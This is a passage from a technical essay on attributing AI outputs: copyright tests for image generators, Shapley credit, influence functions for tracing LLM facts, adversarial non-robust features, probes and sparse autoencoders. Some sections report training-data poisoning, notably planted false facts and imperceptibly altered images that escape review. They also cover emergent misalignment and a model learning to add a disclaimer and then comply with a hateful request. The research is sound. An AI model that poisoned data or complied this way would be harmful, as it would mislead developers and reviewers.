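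Kaptur's conclusion that creators should stop building their cases on resemblance goes too far. Every picture has a nearest match in the training set, however little the two have in common, and a digit or a landscape will have many near neighbours. A copyright plaintiff needs a likeness in original elements that would be hard to explain except by copying. The false attribution rate shows that a program that always names the closest image will usually be wrong, but not how often a court would be wrong about a picture that reproduces a distinctive composition in detail.

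### Two shooters

Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If either one had not fired, the victim would still have died. A test that removes one shooter at a time therefore clears both, even though they were the only shooters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a well-known problem for defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have occurred.

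Dai defends the one-at-a-time test in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output, and that if this is true of every piece in turn, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. The shooters are a counterexample to the first step, because two sources can each shape a result even though neither was necessary for it.

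Training data is full of such redundant causes, and Dai and Gifford conjecture that they explain attribution decay. If a large training set repeats the important features in many places, no single image, person or artist is indispensable. Removing duplicates, which generally reduces memorization, might then make outputs easier to attribute.

Their own experiments fit this explanation. Removing a random group of 316 digits could leave some outputs unchanged, because similar digits remained in the other groups. In an earlier experiment by Dai and Gifford, each group was a whole class, such as one digit or one type of garment. When they removed a class, the ensembles produced fewer images of it, so the outputs did depend on the class as a whole.

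The false attribution rate has the same weakness. Suppose a model produces an image after learning from two nearly identical photographs. If the closer one is removed from the training data, the other remains, so the output stays much the same and its nearest match does not change. The procedure counts this as a false attribution, although the model may have learned the image from both photographs. A high rate shows that the nearest match was seldom necessary to produce the output, though it may still have had an influence.

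### Removing groups

One remedy is to remove the redundant sources together. In the example of works on a line, suppose the works at 8.5 and 9 belong to the same author. Removing both leaves only [1, 3], and the permissible set shrinks from [2, 8.5] back to [2, 3]. The work at 9 alone supports a claim to what lies above 8.5, and the work at 8.5 alone supports no claim, but together they support a claim to everything above 3. Liang and Lu prove that a group's claim is always at least as large as its members' separate claims combined, which they see as a source of bargaining power for creators who sue or license collectively.

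A diffusion ensemble is badly suited to this kind of test unless the researchers choose the groups before training. In the table of six artists, removing A and F together switches off all four components. If there are 22 components and removing each artist switches off half of them, removing two artists typically leaves five or six running, and removing five may leave none. Dai and Gifford note in their earlier paper that they did not consider removing several sources at once.

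*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) describes a suitable design for ordinary diffusion models. The paper compares two retrained models, one trained without a set of images that share a subject or style and the other without an equally large random set. Losing any large batch of images changes a model somewhat, so only a change beyond what the random deletion causes is evidence that the shared subject or style had an influence of its own.

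Deciding who belongs in a group is harder. Removing enough data will change any output. Dai and Gifford remark that an investigator who treats the whole training set as one unit can attribute every image correctly but learns nothing. The law groups works by owner, but works with different owners often give the model the same information. A painter's imitators may supply the painter's style, for example, and the painter has no right to sue over the use of their pictures.

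### Dividing the credit

Another reply is to give each source a share of the credit. The standard method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation. The sources join the training set one at a time, and each receives credit for the change that its arrival causes. Since the result depends on who comes first, the **Shapley value** is the average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the quantity of interest when the training set is S, for example the probability of a certain output, then source i receives

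φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(sources before i, plus i) − v(sources before i) ]

With two shooters, whoever comes first in the order receives all the credit, so each averages one half.

Suppose an image generator can paint a lighthouse in a certain style only if it has learned the lighthouse from photographer C and the style from either painter A or painter B, who are interchangeable. The three artists' work can be added to the training data in six possible orders. C's work completes what the generator needs in four of them, A's in one, and B's in one.

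| Source | Credit when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Painter A | 0 | 1/6 |
| Painter B | 0 | 1/6 |
| Photographer C | 1 | 2/3 |

Removing one source at a time assigns the painters no credit. Under Shapley values they do receive credit, and the shares of all the sources always add up to the whole effect.

The method is better suited to dividing a royalty pool than to assigning blame. If a thousand painters could each have supplied the style, each gets a thousandth of the credit for it, which may be a fair payment but is hardly a reason to hold that an output infringes any one painter's work. The method also rewards copying. If A and B share the credit equally and A reposts the same pictures under a second name, A controls two of three interchangeable sources and collects two thirds. Anyone who reposted another artist's work without permission would also earn a share, unless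 whoever runs the scheme identifies the copies first, which requires someone to recognize them.

An exact calculation also requires the model's behaviour for every possible subset of the training data, and even 30 artists form more than a billion subsets, so any practical scheme would rely on estimates. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that existing attribution methods are not reliable or robust enough for real-world use. The team, from Sony AI, proposes a new method based on unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to reduce the effect of chosen data.

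### Memorized images and larger models

Attribution decay describes averages, and Dai and Gifford acknowledge that a model can still produce an attributable image after training on vast amounts of data. They cite earlier research in which commercial-scale image generators, trained on about a billion images, produced near-identical copies of training images about once in a million images. That is rare for any one user but could add up to many copies for a popular service. Because it describes averages, attribution decay offers weaker protection than differential privacy, which covers even the most unusual item. Dai and Gifford say that their generated faces are often causally independent of the real people in the training data, which leaves room for exceptions.

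The figure of a billion is also about 6,000 times the size of Dai and Gifford's largest training set. Their 2024 paper extends the trend line to 100 million images and predicts changes too small to see, but the trend was not statistically significant on two of the paper's five distance measures. The published study found significant decay on all four of its measures, including one that had not reached significance in 2024. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size at commercial scale is an extrapolation.

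According to MIT, it is an open question whether large language models show the same decay. Dai and Gifford expect to find the decay in other kinds of model because redundancy is a property of the data.

They also propose that a company could keep generating images and release only those with a very small counterfactual radius. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such advances if they want to claim that their outputs do not derive from individual people's work. But a small radius can be misleading for the images that matter most. Suppose a training set contains a thousand copies of a famous photograph, each treated as a separate unit, and the model reproduces the photograph. Removing any one copy leaves 999, so the radius is close to zero and the image passes the filter, although any viewer would recognize it. To prevent this, the company would have to find all the copies and treat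 them as one unit.

### More copying and less liability

If every added work makes the others less necessary, a company could reduce its liability for outputs by copying more. Dai acknowledges this in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), saying that for those who regard training on other people's data as infringement, it is ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Liang and Lu's criterion has the same consequence. They note that if lawmakers adopt it only after generated works have flooded a market, very few creators will be able to show that an output depended critically on their work.

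David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* shows how removing an artist's work from the training data could become an issue in court. Yavuz asked whether a generator could still produce something like the painting if its developer removed all of Hockney's work. Dai called the case speculative but said it could if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data. Parodies and photographs in which the painting appears would be enough. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) makes a similar point about Picasso. In both cases, the artist's expression still reaches the output through other people's files because, as Kaptur puts it, removal takes out one file and the work survives in its reproductions. Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince caused the same problem for near access-freeness.

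Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability appears to refute access, which a copyright plaintiff normally has to show. This is doubtful, because a developer that trained on a work had access to it. Having a second recording of a tune at hand would not help a songwriter who had copied it from the first. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann made the same objection to near access-freeness. A small radius would be more relevant to whether a likeness is a coincidence, but only if the investigator had first removed every version of the work.

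Copyright law can also address the perverse incentive. Yavuz points out that a company may be liable for how it trained a model even if it isn't liable for a particular output. Ross Intelligence lost its case over Westlaw's headnotes on this basis. Under such a rule, each additional work a company copies without permission adds to its potential liability.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity was due to copying or coincidence. He said the study gives reason to think that attribution will fail for "interesting models", so courts and technologists will have to find other ways to assess copying. Kaptur recommends that developers make records before training, such as lists of the files they used and the licences they obtained. These could show whether a developer had a work and whether it paid for it, but not how much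 the work contributed to a given picture.

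## Tracing a language model's facts to its training text

Even a complete list of training files would not show which of them a language model learned a particular fact from. Suppose a model continues the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". A text search can find training passages that say where the college is, and any reader can see that they support the answer. An influence method instead estimates which passages made the model more likely to write "USA", whatever those passages say. The search applies the recognizability standard, and the influence method applies the dependence standard. Even when the output is a plain fact, the two methods often find largely different text.

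### The influence function

Retraining a language model without each passage in turn would be far too expensive. An **influence function** estimates the result from the finished model. For a training passage d and a query q (the prompt with its answer), it is

influence(d, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

where g_d and g_q are the gradients of the model's forecasting error on d and on q. The Hessian H describes how the average training error curves as the parameters change. Multiplying g_d by H⁻¹ turns the passage's pull on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would move without it, allowing for the pull of all the other data. Multiplying by g_q then gives the effect of that movement on q. Divided by the number of training passages, the result estimates how much the error on q would rise if d had been missing from the training data.

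For example, a model might have a single parameter, θ, that has to predict the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared difference as the error. Training sets θ to the mean, 4. For the value 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1. Since there are four values, the formula predicts that removing the 10 would move θ by −6/4, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 gives 2. With a thousand values, the predicted shift would be within 0.1% of the true one.

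The formula works this well only if the error has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Neural networks meet neither condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that for them, the formula instead approximates the "proximal Bregman response function". This is roughly what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to forget d while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to compute, so practical methods use a simpler matrix, and many compress the gradients as well.

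### Support and influence in 365 million passages

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied both approaches to an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole training corpus, 160 billion tokens of English web text in 365 million passages. For each of 5,415 factual queries, they ranked every passage by three methods. BM25, a standard search formula, counts the words a passage shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Gecko is a neural network that compares meanings. TrackStar, their own method, is a form of influence function that rescales all gradients to the same length, so that passages with unusually large gradients do not dominate the rankings.

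They scored the top ten passages for support and influence. To measure support, they used a separate language model to classify whether each passage stated or implied the fact. In a manual check, 13% of its positive labels and 11% of its negative labels were wrong. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

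| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Text search was much better at finding passages that support a fact, but the passages TrackStar chose had more than twice as much effect on the model. Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. The sentences labelled as stating a fact raised its probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

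The influence test favours TrackStar, however, because one training step on d changes the error on q by roughly −η g_q·g_d, and TrackStar ranks passages by a refined version of the same product. The test also measures what a passage would add now, not what it contributed during training, and a passage that has already taught the model a fact may have little left to add. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the usual gradient for a token, which contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one at 0.2 gets 0.8, so influence methods give less weight to sentences the model has learned better.

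### Influential passages that do not state the fact

For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About as many shared at least part of a name with the fact.

Many of the others seem to have made a particular answer more likely in general. Across all the queries, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. "English" is a good guess when the model doesn't know which language something is in, and each training text containing the word can make the model slightly more likely to guess it. When asked about the language of *Présent*, the model wrongly answered English. One of the most influential passages was a website notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages.

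Names can have a similar effect. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a political scientist in California named Alemayehu Mariam. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses a nationality from a name. In another case, a passage saying that someone was born in Amsterdam indirectly supported the answer that this person's native language was Dutch.

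Other results look like errors. The top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit was an ad for a podcast about comics. A reader would reject both this ad and the passage about the Californian professor as sources. The professor passage may have influenced the model, while the ad is probably a false attribution, but the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on. Larger models may therefore rely more on text that states the facts, though the best current models are far larger than those tested.

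### Checking influence by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions against models trained without the relevant text. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then a second one without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. They also deleted sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved. For example, with Warsaw no longer competing, the model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital.

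That left 261 facts that only the full model had learned. The deleted sentences mattered for these facts, so a good influence method should rank them highly. Of the top ten sentences from the most consistent method overall, 19% contained both names and 66% contained only one. Also, 22% of the sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23," because rescaling the gradients gives a single name more weight in a short text. The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences for one construction were examples of it.

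A sentence with only one of the names may still be a correct attribution. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents that contained both names, repeated that part of the training, and found that such documents do not fully explain how a model learns a fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that still answered many questions correctly in Persian after researchers removed every Persian sentence containing both subject and object from the training data. Some of that knowledge may have come from English text. Removing a broader set of text based on the subject lowered accuracy, while removing a similar amount of random text hardly changed it. Evidently, text that never states a fact can still help a model learn it.

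Yu and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned a model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, so the model could have learned the answers only from those documents. When one document described each function, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the true sources. With 50 differently worded documents per function, it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more carefully, fell from 70% to 45%. Documents that imitated the query's wording but were about other functions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 still performed well, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

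Redundancy had also weakened attribution in image generators, but here the method caused much of the failure. Only a few tokens in each document carried the evidence, and the usual score averaged them with all the others. Yu and colleagues removed the factor 1 − p and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The changes also helped on a separate set of real facts. Deleting the documents that the modified EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining the model reduced accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% for the original EK-FAC. Some of the gap that Chang and colleagues found may therefore reflect poor estimates of influence rather than a real difference between support and cause.

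Much better estimates are possible, but they take more computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters, and MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods against 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small older model. MAGIC scored 0.98, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18.

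MAGIC is narrower in scope than the other methods. It predicts how this particular model would have turned out without some of its training data, given the same starting values and the same order of data. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the predictions become less accurate as the share of data removed grows. A developer could run it for a serious incident involving fine-tuning, but not for every factual answer from a model trained on trillions of tokens.

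### Verbatim matches for users

Text search already works at the scale of a full training set. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models with all of that model's training data, up to 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so the system can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance using the BM25 scoring formula.

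In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and listed documents containing it, and a user could open the original web page to judge its reliability. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer, or even as evidence or citations for it. The same words may appear in a joke or a denial, and the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded text.

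Exact matching also fails when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that appeared in many files. For longer snippets, the true source no longer ranked first.

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts, once by text similarity (BM25) and once by estimated influence (EK-FAC). For a model with 1 billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. They propose using text search to pick candidates and an influence method to reorder them. This saves a great deal of computing, but it misses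 any influential document that the search leaves out.

### Choosing an answer for a purpose

A reader who wants to know whether a statement is true needs text that supports it. A reliable page that states the fact is useful whether or not the model learned from it, but even a perfect causal trace to "Buenos Aires, October 23." would not help.

A developer who wants to stop a model from repeating an error needs to find the cause, if it has one that can be removed. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false examples in which Canada replaced Italy, and the model began to make the same substitution in its answers. Deleting the ten most influential examples for each name and retraining reduced these errors more than deleting the examples that simpler methods picked. Ordinary mistakes may have no such source. Of 1,592 wrong answers that Chang and colleagues traced, only 28.5% had a passage among the top ten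 that stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were arguably right, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed comedian. Most of the other passages suggested that the model had guessed from partial information. In such cases, there is no false sentence to delete, so adding text with the correct answer is more promising.

Payment is a harder problem. Nobody owns the fact that Carleton College is in the United States, but a licensing scheme could still pay authors for what their texts contribute to a model. Those payments should depend on influence, but under current estimates money would go to the website with the repeated notice about English. Technical choices would also decide who gets paid, since rescaling gradients favours short fragments and not rescaling them favours long, irrelevant documents. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unfair compensation" and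 "unwarranted blame". Paying for supporting passages would be easier to explain and audit, but every outlet that printed the same agency report would qualify, however little the model had learned from its copy.

The case for influence methods is strongest when a developer is tracing the origin of a harmful behaviour, because the text responsible may look nothing like the result. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) searched the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model for examples that influence methods ranked first for many prompts but similarity search did not retrieve. One example paired a request for a hateful monologue, presented as fiction from a distant future, with a response that noted safety concerns, added a disclaimer and then complied. This example ranked first for prompts as different as one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and one about a negligence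 case. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not retrain the model without the example.

Quirke and colleagues report a case that includes that further step. Researchers used their software to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. Filtering out the data that the software identified reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier, which selects text that is recognizably harmful. A ranking can be useful here even if many of its entries are wrong, because the developer can delete the whole batch and check whether the behaviour fades. But an author who is owed money, or a supplier accused of providing the harmful data, needs the ranking to be right about a particular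 text.

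## What a neural network uses and what people can name

Influence methods trace an output back to training text. One can also ask what a trained network relies on in its input and internal calculations. Here the recognizability standard would count only features that a person can name, such as ears in a photograph or the past tense in a sentence. A 2019 experiment with image classifiers gave early evidence that this standard leaves out much of what networks use.

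### Pictures with the wrong labels

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change too slight for most people to notice can make it badly wrong about a picture it had classified correctly. Researchers had known about these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, for years, and many regarded them as defects in the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the changes affect patterns that people cannot make sense of but that do help to tell the classes apart.

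They tested this in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. Take each training picture, say of a dog, pick another class, say cat, and alter the picture slightly until the classifier calls it a cat.
3. Label the altered picture "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures and labels alone, and test it on unaltered photographs.

To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of dogs, ships and frogs with the wrong labels. Each picture in CIFAR-10, one of the datasets used, has 3,072 colour values. If the permitted change to a picture were spread evenly across them, each value would move by about two steps on a scale of 255.

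The experiment had two versions. In the random version, each picture received a randomly chosen label. In the fixed version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
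| Altered pictures, random version | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed version | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed version is more informative, because a person who learned from it would conclude that dogs are called cats and get every ordinary photograph wrong. The classifier got 43.7% of them right, so it must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

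Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this remains true when an adversary chooses the worst small alteration δ for each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Neither condition mentions people. But people still see a dog after the alteration, so they can't be relying on a pattern that the alteration reverses.

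Ilyas and colleagues argue that, for a classifier, ears or a tail are no more natural than any other pattern that predicts the label. They conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only the ears would satisfy the recognizability standard but omit other influences on the model's output. To get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful, developers would have to build human preferences into the training.

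### Real features, bugs or tangled concepts

Leakage is a simpler explanation for some of the accuracy in the random version. An alteration that pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat" may add a faint trace of something visibly catlike, which then correlates with the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, using only features that small alterations cannot reverse. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 23.5% in the random version, and a more complex classifier might have found more leakage. In the fixed version its accuracy was only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain that result.

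Other alterations fool a classifier without helping a new one learn to classify ordinary photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built alterations designed to fool one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time. Standard alterations of the same size fooled the newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed relabelling with the new alterations, a classifier trained on the resulting images got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right and mostly learned the visible, wrong rule. With standard alterations of that size, it got 23.7% right. In their *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist, said they had never claimed otherwise, and argued that fixing the bugs would leave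 the useful non-robust features in place.

Nakkiran also pointed out that, by the symmetry of the experiment, a supplier of training data could alter the pictures imperceptibly, keep every label correct, and still cause the trained classifier to label cats as birds and dogs as deer about 44% of the time. A reviewer who checked the data would see normal pictures with correct labels and clear the supplier.

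Critics also question whether the non-robust features carry general information about the pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extracted them from Tiny-ImageNet, a labelled collection, and trained other kinds of network on them. A network trained with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with the full pictures. A diffusion model, which learns without labels, kept only 14.1% with these features but 86.1% with robust ones. On this evidence, the non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training than general information about the pictures.

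A fourth account is that the patterns consist of ordinary features that overlap inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has internal units, provided that few of them occur at once, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps do little harm on normal pictures, but an attacker can change many unrelated features slightly so that their combined effect activates a target feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in small artificial networks, with 100 features represented in 20 units, that more overlap made a network easier to fool and that training a network to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of overlap.

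Both this account and the one from 2019 predict that a classifier can learn from the mislabelled pictures, so the experiment's result doesn't favor either. They differ on what better tools could achieve. If Gorton and Lewis are right, such tools could separate much of what looks like noise into parts that people can name. But if some useful patterns have no human counterpart, people could not name those patterns even with better tools.

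*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images. Classifiers trained on the altered images reached 59% accuracy on tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where it would give 50%. To a specialist, the training images would have looked unchanged but wrongly labelled. When the researchers instead trained classifiers to depend mainly on robust features, accuracy on the tissue samples fell from 89% to 76%. But when the images were corrupted by blurring, noise and similar changes, those classifiers got 46% right and the ordinary ones 25%. A hospital with different equipment would want to know that its classifier depends on fragile patterns, even if nobody can say what they are.

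### Reading a property from a language model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer recalculates. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers while leaving the model unchanged. If a probe can tell from a word's activations whether the word is a noun or a verb, this does not show that the model uses grammar, because the probe may have learned the task by itself, and the model may carry information that it never uses.

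Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on how much a probe learns by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

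| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network did almost as well on meaningless tags. The check can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second, at 31.4. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

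*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags do not behave like grammar. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its tag in the control task never changes, so memorization is the best strategy there. Researchers now design the control to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a reasoning trace will succeed. States from early in the trace succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes beat them in all 50 cases at the main layers.

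Even a selective probe can find information that the model does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe could tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy for one such network, nearly the same as for a network trained on mixed tenses (82.9%). Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the network started with. When the researchers started a network of the same design from random vectors, a probe for tense reached only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

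A failed probe is weak evidence too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe may miss information that is present in a form no linear rule can extract.

### Deleting what the probe found

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it and checking how the model's behavior changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to detect a property in BERT's activations, removed the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the same answer. BERT then predicted words from what remained. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

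| | Part of speech | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (constant guess) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 85.1% (59.3%) |
| Word prediction before deletion | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| After deleting the property | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| After deleting random directions | 89.7% | 93.8% |

The probe could detect both part of speech and phrase starts well, but only deleting part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words. In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting part of speech lowered accuracy by 23.7 percentage points and deleting phrase starts lowered it by 0.8. The probe's success was thus a poor guide to whether BERT used a property. The phrase information might still have mattered earlier in the network, since the deletions changed only the final representation.

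Deletion can also produce false attributions, because properties overlap. To erase the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop would have occurred without targeting grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated deletions with two methods intended to remove the target property more precisely.

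Researchers can also swap information instead of deleting it, a technique called activation patching. They might run a model on a question about the capital of France, replace some of its activations with those from the same question about Italy, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This measures counterfactual influence inside the network, even if nobody knows what those activations represent.

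### Features that come with labels

Researchers who build a probe have to choose the property first, so they cannot find a feature that nobody has thought of. A **sparse autoencoder** works in the other order: it splits the activations into features, and people or other models then try to name them. It represents an activation vector h as

h = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, each a is the strength of that feature, and e is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training makes e small while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Gorton and Lewis, who applied the method to image networks, allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time.

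A dictionary can contain millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels after reading the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Researchers score a label by giving it to another model with new passages and asking which ones activate the feature. Suppose the label is "rain" and half of 100 passages activate the feature. If the model identifies 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 of the others, it is right about 90% of the passages.

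This test uses a program in place of a person to check whether a feature is recognizable. A feature can pass without affecting anything the model writes. A feature that tracks a secret coin toss would score low even if it determined the next word, so a researcher who set aside badly labelled features would miss it. Scores also depend on which passages the researchers choose, because a label may fit the passages where the feature is strongest but be uninformative about the many where it is weak.

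The leftover e can also contain information that has little effect on the usual measure of reconstruction, the share of variance explained. Suppose an activation moves by about 10 units with the topic of a text and by 1 unit, up or down, with the coin. The topic then contributes a variance of about 100 and the coin a variance of 1. A dictionary that captures only the topic explains about 99% of the variance but leaves the coin entirely in e.

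*Beyond Decodability* (2026) found something similar in a real network, a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could still read the sounds of speech from the top layers, but those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variance in the activations. Information can therefore be present even when it accounts for little of the variance. Researchers can also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. But an average over many texts may hide the effect of something the reconstruction omits that matters in only a few of them.

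Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed an image network's activations more accurately, with the same number of active features, when the network had been trained to resist adversarial alterations. They take this as a sign that such training reduces superposition. The result also suggests that networks that depend less on patterns people can't see are easier to divide into parts, though the network tested was a fairly small image classifier, not a language model.

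In practical tests, the labelled features have not replaced ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used them to detect known properties under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and unreliable labels. They helped on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts with a probe direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers alter it, and examines whether the autoencoder features closest to it in direction are responsible for that effect. According to the paper, neither a good reconstruction nor a clear label guarantees that a feature has a causal role. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for suggesting features that nobody had thought to look for, which researchers can then test by deleting or changing them.

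### Information that a particular observer can use

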